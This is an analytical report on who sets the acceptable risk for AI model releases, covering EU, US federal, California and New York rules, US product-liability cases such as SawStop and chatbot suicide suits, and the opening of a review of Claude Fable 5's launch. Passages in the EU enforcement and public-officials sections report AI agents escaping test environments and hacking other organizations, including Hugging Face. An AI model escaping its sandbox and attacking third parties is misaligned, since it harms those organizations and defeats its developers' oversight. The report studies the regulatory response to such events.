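|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | Before release, and again if the risk changes | The developer's own limits, with a safety margin | Only in the choice of safeguards |
| EU enforcement | The European Commission | Mostly after release | Whether a measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Yes, because the measure must be proportionate |
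| US federal framework | Officially the developer, after government testing | Before release | Unpublished | Unknown |
| California and New York | The developer | Before release | The developer's own published framework | Only if the developer wants it to |

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires these developers to test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

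Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the relevant companies have signed it. A company that does not sign has to prove to the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The code's section on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lets the developer set the limit on risk. For each risk, the developer defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level, so the developer has to plan for a more dangerous model before it has one. Every developer that signs the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks,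 loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. OpenAI stopped assessing manipulation under its own framework in April 2025, which the code doesn't allow a signatory to do.

If the risk of a model is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or keep the model off the market. The developer must also apply a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests missed, improvements after release, and safeguards that attackers may defeat. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not give a number. Suppose a developer accepts a model for general release only if it solves fewer than 30% of a set of virology tasks. The model solves 26%, but better tools could add 6 points over the next year. The developer then has to treat the score as 32%, so the model fails.

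This margin has the opposite effect to a non-inferiority margin, because it makes a product fail even if it is just inside the limit.

Under the code, a model's usefulness is not a factor in deciding whether to accept a risk. Under its own policy, Anthropic considers whether the benefits justify the risks. The code mentions lost capability only in its introduction, which encourages targeted safeguards that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A developer whose classifier blocked every question about biology would probably not break the code. But developers write their own risk tiers, so one that cares about usefulness can set them higher.

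The developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release, but does not need its approval. In the report, the developer justifies the remaining risk, lists the conditions that would undermine this justification, and describes how it made the release decision. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later, when the public may already have been using the model for three weeks.

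### Lighter treatment for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires less of a developer whose model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators access after release or update its report every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer doesn't have to publish summaries either.

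To qualify, the new model must pose no materially different risks from an older "safe reference model". It must also score no higher than that model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. In this invented example, nothing else suggests that either new model is riskier than the reference.

| Model | General ability | Dangerous biology | Similarly safe or safer? |
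|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70 | 30 | – |
| New model, slightly weaker overall | 68 | 30 | Yes |
| New model, stronger but with biology removed | 80 | 10 | No |

The stronger model fails even though it knows much less about dangerous biology. The reason is that general ability can help an attacker in ways a biology test misses. But most developers are trying to make a strong model safer, and the rule rewards them only for releasing a weaker one.

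A safer variant qualifies easily if its own baseline can serve as the reference, which requires that the baseline has been through the full assessment and that the developer found its risks acceptable. A developer that withholds the baseline as too dangerous can't use it as the reference, so the variant gets no relief. This is sensible, because the variant's safety then depends entirely on its safeguards, which outsiders should test.

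The rule also gives some protection against the gradual decline that worries drug researchers. A reference model must have completed the whole assessment, so a model that skipped part of it apparently can't serve as the next reference. The exception is any model that was on the market before the code appeared, which can be a reference as long as nobody has good grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

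The code separately exempts developers from securing a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption rests on a form of the marginal-risk argument, which is hard to dispute here because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, now allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk.

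*Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer its own safeguards, which the Commission can make binding. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the developer first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

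The burden of proof therefore shifts to the Commission after release. A developer has to justify its model before the public gets it, but the Commission needs its own evidence to demand more safeguards later. Any measure must also be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission would find it hard to defend a recall if a classifier would deal with the danger. This means the model's usefulness protects the developer at this stage, even though it was irrelevant to the code's acceptance test.

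The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with developers as its preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve. The first serious case concerns events before any release. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organizations. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating and that lawyers doubted whether the Act applied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

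The wording of the Act supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't act until a model is on sale, although an agent that escapes during testing can do as much damage as one a customer has bought. The exclusion would help a developer less if the model was already on the market when it escaped.

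### The American order and its unpublished framework

The United States has no comparable law for general-purpose models. Instead, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biological weapons are not a factor in this designation, though European regulators and the companies themselves treat them as a leading danger.

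A developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model, and the two sides together choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than that. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

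The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for new models. It doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds that a model is dangerous. The classified test determines whether a model is powerful enough to be covered by the process, not whether it is safe enough for the public.

The order accounts for lost capability in one way, by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access for trusted partners serves the same purpose by giving defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the model.

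The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but did not disclose the document, the measures it used or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). This came only weeks after the agents' break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, warned that the process could influence how companies develop AI while its details remained confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

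### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government influenced one release before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

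Two weeks after the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval, though this rests on one unnamed source.

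OpenAI complied but argued publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer networks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On July 8 the administration dropped its objection to a wider release, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the first partners got it. A White House official denied that this was an approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

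### Licensing or cooperation

Critics say this amounts to a licensing system, and the headline of Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it "de facto" licensing. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Whether it amounts to licensing depends on how free a company is to refuse. A developer that has just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market has good reason to accept a request, even if no law requires it to.

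The administration can reply that its order rules out licensing, that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and that the delay lasted less than two weeks. The White House has also said that it does not oversee AI models, because doing so would harm free speech and innovation. No public evidence shows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. GPT-5.6 is a single case from before the framework was complete, so it may not show how the framework works now.

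Still, officials who approve individual customers are doing what a licensing office does, and calling the process voluntary may leave developers with less protection than a licensing law would. A company that agrees to a request gets none of the safeguards that the First Amendment would probably require in such a law, and it may have no decision to challenge in court because nobody has formally refused it anything.

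The government has a better reason to keep its test secret than to keep its standard secret. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried officials most. It could still publish the standard. For example, it could announce that the public may not have a model that can take over a typical hospital network without human help, while keeping its practice networks secret. If it had published the standard, OpenAI would have known what it had to show, and others could have argued about whether the standard was too strict.

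### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company measures dangerous abilities and how it reviews them before deciding to release a model. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a model.

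New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This set a test for release, similar to the reasonableness test in negligence law, that a court could have applied regardless of what the company's own framework allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition. The law now closely follows California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

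| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk at release | None | None |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

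Neither law therefore sets a threshold for release. A company can accept a high risk as long as its framework allows this and it describes the risk honestly. It can also decide how much capability to give up for safety. The laws give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a state can more easily prove that a company broke a precise commitment than that its safeguards failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

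The fines are also small. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on Mowshowitz's figure for its third-quarter revenue. Publicity may matter more than the fines, since customers, journalists and investors can compare what a company promised with what it did. A California company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the reasons for the change within 30 days, which makes it harder to quietly weaken a promise just before a release.

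California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a large AI model. A developer can disregard the danger from information already in a library or on a website, but not from information available only from a rival's model. This prevents two companies from each using the other's release to excuse its own.

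### Public officials or developers

The strongest reason for giving the decision to public officials is that a developer doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes. Weighing the two possible mistakes gave a limit of $B/(B+H)$ on the probability that a released model is unacceptable, or 10% when the harm $H$ of a wrong release is nine times the benefit $B$ lost by a wrong refusal. Suppose the developer would receive half of the benefit and suffer a tenth of the harm, with the rest falling on other people. If it considers only its own interests, its limit is

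$$\frac{0.5B}{0.5B+0.9B} \approx 36\%$$

The developer would release a model with a 30% chance of being unacceptable, even though the public as a whole would be better off without it. Giving the developer more information would not correct this, because its estimate of the probability may already be accurate.

Officials can err in the other direction. Suppose an official would take the blame for all of the harm but feel only a tenth of the lost benefit. The official's limit is then

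$$\frac{0.1B}{0.1B+9B} \approx 1\%$$

and the official would block many models that the public would be better off having. In practice, officials who want their country to win a technological race may be closer to the developer's limit than to this one. But voters can remove a government whose judgment they dislike, and the people whom a company puts at risk have no such power over its executives.

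Developers know more about their models than governments do. They study a model for months, while the American order gives the government at most 30 days with it before trusted partners get it. When the European code appeared, the experts who had led its drafting said the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people for regulation to succeed. The gap is partly due to money. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the same experts pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had hired experts from the leading companies by recruiting them directly and paying much more than government usually does.

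Governments have been quicker to review models before release than to respond after a release or an accident. Government review of GPT-5.6 delayed its public release by 13 days, which is shorter than OpenAI's own pause in training its latest models two months later. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission asked for information in October and had not opened formal proceedings by early December. A developer can switch off a model or tighten a classifier within hours, so governments' powers to act after release can't replace a developer's own readiness to act.

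The most serious objection specific to the American process is the risk of political abuse. An official who approves customers one at a time can reward the government's friends and punish its critics. If the standard is secret, nobody outside can tell whether this has happened. The European procedure reduces the risk because the Commission must show that its measures are necessary, hear the company before fining it, and defend the fine in court. These protections are one reason the Commission moves slowly.

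Estimating a risk depends mostly on knowledge, while deciding how much risk other people should have to accept depends mostly on legitimacy. This suggests that developers should do most of the measuring, with outsiders checking their work, and that public bodies should set the limit on risk. Europe and the two states require developers to measure and explain the risk but let them choose the limit. In the GPT-5.6 case, the US government controlled who could use the model without telling the public what risk it would accept.

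## How courts judge a safer design after someone is harmed

A court usually hears about a product after it has injured someone, while a regulator has to judge a model by what it might do. The injury proves that the product was dangerous, but not that the manufacturer should have sold a different one. American courts decide whether it should have mostly by comparing the product with a safer design. A jury may therefore have to decide how much usefulness a company should have given up for safety, a decision that the AI laws of California and New York leave to the developer.

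### The cost of a precaution

The comparison comes from negligence law, where the best-known test is Judge Learned Hand's in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. If he had been aboard, he could not have kept the barge from breaking loose, but he could have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept it afloat. The court decided that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking.

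Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, and the size of the loss, $L$. A person who skips the precaution is careless if

$$B < PL$$

Most precautions only reduce a risk. If a safer design lowers the probability from $P_0$ to $P_1$, the comparison becomes

$$B < (P_0 - P_1)L$$

Hand offered the algebra as an illustration, and juries rarely calculate anything because they seldom have the numbers. The formula is a break-even rule, so it is more lenient than the British rule of gross disproportion.

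### The reasonable alternative design

Courts can follow or ignore the "restatements" of state law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 2(b) of the institute's 1998 restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe" (quoted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*).

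The injured person has to propose a safer design and show that it would have prevented or reduced the injury. The design must be "technologically feasible and practical", according to a draft of the restatement quoted in New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions. The court or jury then weighs the design's cost and any lost usefulness against the danger it would have avoided. They can favor the safer design even if it works a little less well, which a strict necessity test would not allow.

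Twerski and Henderson, the two professors who drafted section 2(b), describe its origins in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009). They based it on Hand's formula but kept the word "negligence" out of the rule, because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was. They report that the overwhelming majority of American jurisdictions let a jury hear a design claim only if the injured person offers a plausible alternative. They were assessing their own work, though, and some states disagree, including Florida, whose Supreme Court rejected the requirement in 2015. Clune (2024) objects that the requirement lets judges dismiss cases before a jury can weigh the evidence.

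The rule compares designs within one kind of product. Twerski and Henderson wanted to keep courts from condemning a whole category of products, such as cigarettes, for doing more harm than good. A court could fault a company for selling a chatbot without a classifier, but not for selling chatbots at all. If nobody knows how to make the most capable models safe, a person injured by one may have no alternative design to propose. The restatement's commentary makes an exception for very dangerous products with little use, but a capable AI model has many uses.

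### When the manufacturer has to justify its design

California makes these cases easier to bring. In August 1970 Ray Barker, a substitute operator with little experience, was using a high-lift loader (a machine like a large forklift) on sloping ground at a building site. When the load seemed to tip, his coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he ran. Barker's experts said the loader should have had outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that outriggers were unnecessary on suitable ground and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape.

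In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the jury sided with the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. Justice Tobriner's opinion gave injured people two ways to prove that a design is defective.

| Test | The injured person proves | The manufacturer proves |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 2(b) | A reasonable alternative would have reduced the harm, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | Nothing |
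| *Barker*, consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and this caused the injury | Nothing |
| *Barker*, risk and benefit | The design caused the injury | The design's benefits outweigh its dangers |

Under the third test, the jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the user. Tobriner put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because it knows most about these technical matters.

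A safer design can also cause harm, as the dispute over the seat belts showed. Tobriner cited an earlier case about a car whose fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but made other, more common accidents worse, so the jury had to consider all of these accidents.

### The table saw that could have stopped

In April 2005, Carlos Osorio, a floor installer, was cutting wood on a small Ryobi table saw that his employer had bought for $179 when his hand slipped into the blade. Five years earlier, the inventor Stephen Gass had shown Ryobi a system called SawStop, which detects contact with skin, stops the blade and pulls it below the table, usually leaving only a small cut.

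Gass testified that SawStop would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Ryobi argued that a saw with SawStop would be larger, heavier and more expensive, so it was not a real alternative to a cheap portable one. Its lawyers also got Gass to admit that wet or pressure-treated wood could trigger the system when nobody had touched the blade. The two sides also disputed whether a light portable saw could absorb the force of the blade stopping suddenly.

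The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict under Massachusetts law, which uses the same factors as *Barker*. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, Judge Torruella (2011) explained that it was the jury's job to balance the extra cost and weight, which did not automatically defeat the claim. Osorio did not have to prove that his alternative was better on every factor.

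An extra $150 would have raised the price of this saw by up to 84%, a very large safety tax. Under Hand's formula it could still be worth paying. If each injury costs $1.5 million, the system breaks even when it prevents

$$\frac{150}{1{,}500{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

injuries per saw, or one for every 10,000 saws sold. Most blade injuries are much less serious than that. If the average injury cost $50,000, the system would have to prevent one for every 333 saws. Neither figure includes the extra weight or the false alarms.

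Ryobi also complained that Osorio was attacking a whole category of cheap, light saws. It cited a case about a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body than other models but was cooler and easier to move in, where the judges had ruled that a manufacturer need not sell only the very safest design. Torruella answered that Osorio, unlike someone attacking a whole category, had offered an alternative. That answer is incomplete, because vests with more coverage existed too. The two cases may have ended differently because Massachusetts leaves so much of the balancing to juries. Juries can also disagree with each other. In a similar case from Illinois, a jury sided with Ryobi, although an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013.

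### The federal rule that never came

A verdict binds only the parties to the case, so Ryobi's competitors could keep selling saws without the system. According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, Gass had tried for years to license the system to them. In 2003 Gass and his partners asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, to set a standard for all table saws.

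CPSC's last proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), would require saws to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that approached the spinning blade at one meter per second. CPSC expected this to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with yearly net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. A milder industry standard had required better blade guards on new saws since 2010, but injuries had not fallen by 2021.

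Opponents of the rule worried about SawStop's patents. In 2017 a trade tribunal had barred Bosch from importing a competing saw because it infringed two of them. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up one important patent if the rule took effect, but it owned more than 100 and soon sued another competitor. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) said in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* that the lawsuit cast doubt on the company's assurances. If one company controls the only practical way to meet a safety rule, its competitors may have to pay whatever it asks or leave the market.

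CPSC withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, along with several others. Peter Feldman, its acting chairman, said that CPSC would not pursue rules that reduce consumer choice or favor foreign competitors (SawStop now has a German owner). The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives no new estimate of costs or injuries, so the agency dropped the rule without showing that its earlier figures were wrong. Unless a state acts, individual lawsuits are again the main legal pressure on saw makers.

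### Chatbots and users' deaths

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the complaint alleged that the program misrepresented itself as a real person and a lover. Garcia also faulted the app for not checking users' ages and not letting them exclude indecent content. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to a memory feature that builds a psychiatric profile of children. Her proposed alternative was, in effect, the same app with age checks, filters and less humanlike characters.

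In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go forward but dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment.

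Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the decision as extending courts' reasoning about social media to AI. The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is unrelated to any particular idea, but much harder to apply when the words themselves cause the harm. Hilbert (2026) considers this problem unresolved in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*.

Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on confidential terms, and no jury compared the app with a safer one.

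The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son to depend on it and discussed methods of suicide with him. They say OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the system never ended the conversation. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted text. They want OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically, verify ages and give parents more control. OpenAI denies causing the death. It says the chatbot urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

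The parents have a good argument that their alternative was feasible, because OpenAI already had the monitoring and the ability to refuse. They would still have to show that it would probably have helped, since Adam might have reworded his questions or turned to another chatbot. The effect on other users matters too. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, which is a different danger but involves a similar calculation. At 20 billion messages a week, that is 2 million. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag 1.8 million messages correctly and about 20 million wrongly each week.

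| | Messages a week | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 2 million | 1.8 million |
| All others | About 20 billion | About 20 million |

About 11 of every 12 flagged messages would be false positives. Ending every flagged conversation would place a heavy burden on users, and could cut off people in distress who had nobody else to talk to. Showing the number of a crisis line would be much less of a burden. A jury could find that showing the number is a reasonable safeguard but ending the conversation is not, or it could require ending the conversation only for children or after repeated warnings.

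Hilbert counts dozens of suits that link chatbots to suicide or psychotic breakdown. But of the four landmark rulings in his October 2026 survey, only *Garcia* concerns a chatbot. In another of the four cases, a jury found against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube. The verdict shows that jurors will hold technology companies liable for design choices, but social media feeds are a different product from chatbots.

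### The developer's own safer version as evidence

Osorio needed an outside inventor to show that a safer saw was possible, but someone injured by an AI model might need only the developer's own safer variant. If that variant was ready before the injury, it shows that the design was feasible, and the developer's records show what it cost and how well it performed. The injured person must still prove that the variant would have reduced the harm. A variant that blocks attacks on power grids, for example, would not help prove this in a case about a teenager's suicide. Under the restatement, the injured person must also prove that leaving out the safer design made the product not reasonably safe.

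Federal courts do not allow improvements that a company makes after an injury as proof of a defect, although they may admit them if the company disputes that the change was feasible. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a dangerous product. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 to allow such evidence in strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one. OpenAI added parental controls soon after the Raines sued, so which rule applies could matter in their case.

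Companies may also avoid developing safer products. Osorio alleged that saw makers had rejected SawStop partly because they understood that if one adopted it, the others would face greater liability. The verdict did not establish this, and the price of a license might explain the refusals just as well.

A company's incentive to develop a safer model depends on whether it then deploys that model. Suppose a baseline model injures 100 people, and each has a 20% chance of winning a lawsuit against the company. A safer variant would prevent 80 of the injuries, but its existence would raise each injured person's chance of winning to 50%.

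| The developer's choice | People injured | Chance of winning | Expected successful lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds the safer variant | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Builds it and releases it in place of the baseline | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Builds it but keeps selling the baseline | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In this example, the law rewards a company that builds the safer variant and uses it. The worst choice is to build the variant and not release it, so a company that doubts it will want to release it has a reason not to build it. People injured by the safer variant would probably have less than a 50% chance of winning in court, which strengthens the case for releasing it.

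Refusing to build a safer variant protects a developer from liability less in California than under the Restatement. In California, the manufacturer has to justify its design, and it would have no test results to offer. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff has to prove that a safer design would have worked. An expert witness can sketch a safer saw, but can't easily train a new frontier model to prove this.

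A company's internal doubts can become evidence. Garcia alleged that Google employees had worried that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, and that in 2021 Google decided not to launch the model that came before Character.AI. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Conway found that these allegations supported a plausible inference that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman points out that the court could not yet consider what Google had done to correct the problem. Garcia sued Google for allegedly helping another company release a similar model, not for holding back its own. A company that responds to the ruling by telling its staff to write down fewer concerns may therefore be misreading it.

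### New rules in Europe and a proposal in Congress

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Models already on the market by then stay under the 1985 law unless the developer later changes them substantially. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to propose an alternative design.

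Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later. A developer's safer variant can therefore help show that the original was defective, but it isn't enough by itself. This should make European developers less afraid of building one.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. This lower standard helps most in countries such as Germany, where judges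 usually require much more certainty than "more likely than not". The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, so courts would no longer have to decide this case by case. Injured people and attorneys general could sue developers in federal court, and developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability. States could still adopt stricter rules. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it unless it becomes law before a new Congress meets in January 2027.

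### Harm too large or too widely spread

A lawsuit can take only what a company has. Anthropic had about $131 billion in available money, by Mowshowitz's account. Suppose that is all a company could pay, and that a safeguard costing $300 million a year would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to everyone is

$$0.001 \times \text{\$1 trillion} = \text{\$1 billion}$$

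but the company's expected saving in damages is at most

$$0.001 \times \text{\$131 billion} = \text{\$131 million}$$

Under Hand's formula, a company would have to add the safeguard, but it would refuse to if it considered only its own liability. Compulsory insurance could give it more reason to add the safeguard, though insurers would struggle to price cover for a disaster that has never happened. The worst catastrophes might also leave no working courts to hear a claim.

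Small losses spread over many people are hard to bring to court. If a model's bad advice costs a million people $50 each, the total is $50 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer. They could sue together if their cases were similar enough, but that is less likely when every user had a different conversation. The European directive would not help them, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses.

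It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. A criminal may have used several models to plan an attack, and a court might blame only the criminal. With AI agents, one company may train the model, another may build the agent, and the agent may pass work to other agents. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that agents resemble services as well as products. People who sue over a service usually have to prove that the provider was careless, so developers might prefer to have their agents treated as services. Hilbert believes existing law can handle most cases, but accepts that it has trouble with dividing responsibility, proving fault inside an opaque model and dealing with harms that appear only after release.

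Courts are also slow. Osorio's appeal ended more than six years after his injury. The ruling in *Barker* came more than seven years after the accident, and it sent the case back to a lower court. AI developers replace their models within months, so by the time a court rules that a model should have been safer, the company may have released several more without knowing what the law required.

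## The release of Claude Fable 5, put through the tests

Anthropic, its users and the US government disagreed about Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of the model's release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 went to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Anthropic |
| June 11 | Hidden limits on AI-development requests became visible | Anthropic, after protests |
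| June 12 | Export controls took effect, and both models went offline | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic to comply |
| June 26 | Some US organizations could use Mythos 5 again | The US government |
| June 30 | The export controls ended | The US government |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Anthropic, working with the government |
| August 7 | Fable 5 began answering most everyday biology questions | Anthropic |

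### The launch

Anthropic blocked so much mainly because of concerns about biology. In the system card for both versions, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say.

The most worrying result came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise is weak evidence of how much the model helps because it had only six teams. But a model that can substitute for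 a specialist in crop protection might also substitute for one in weapons work.

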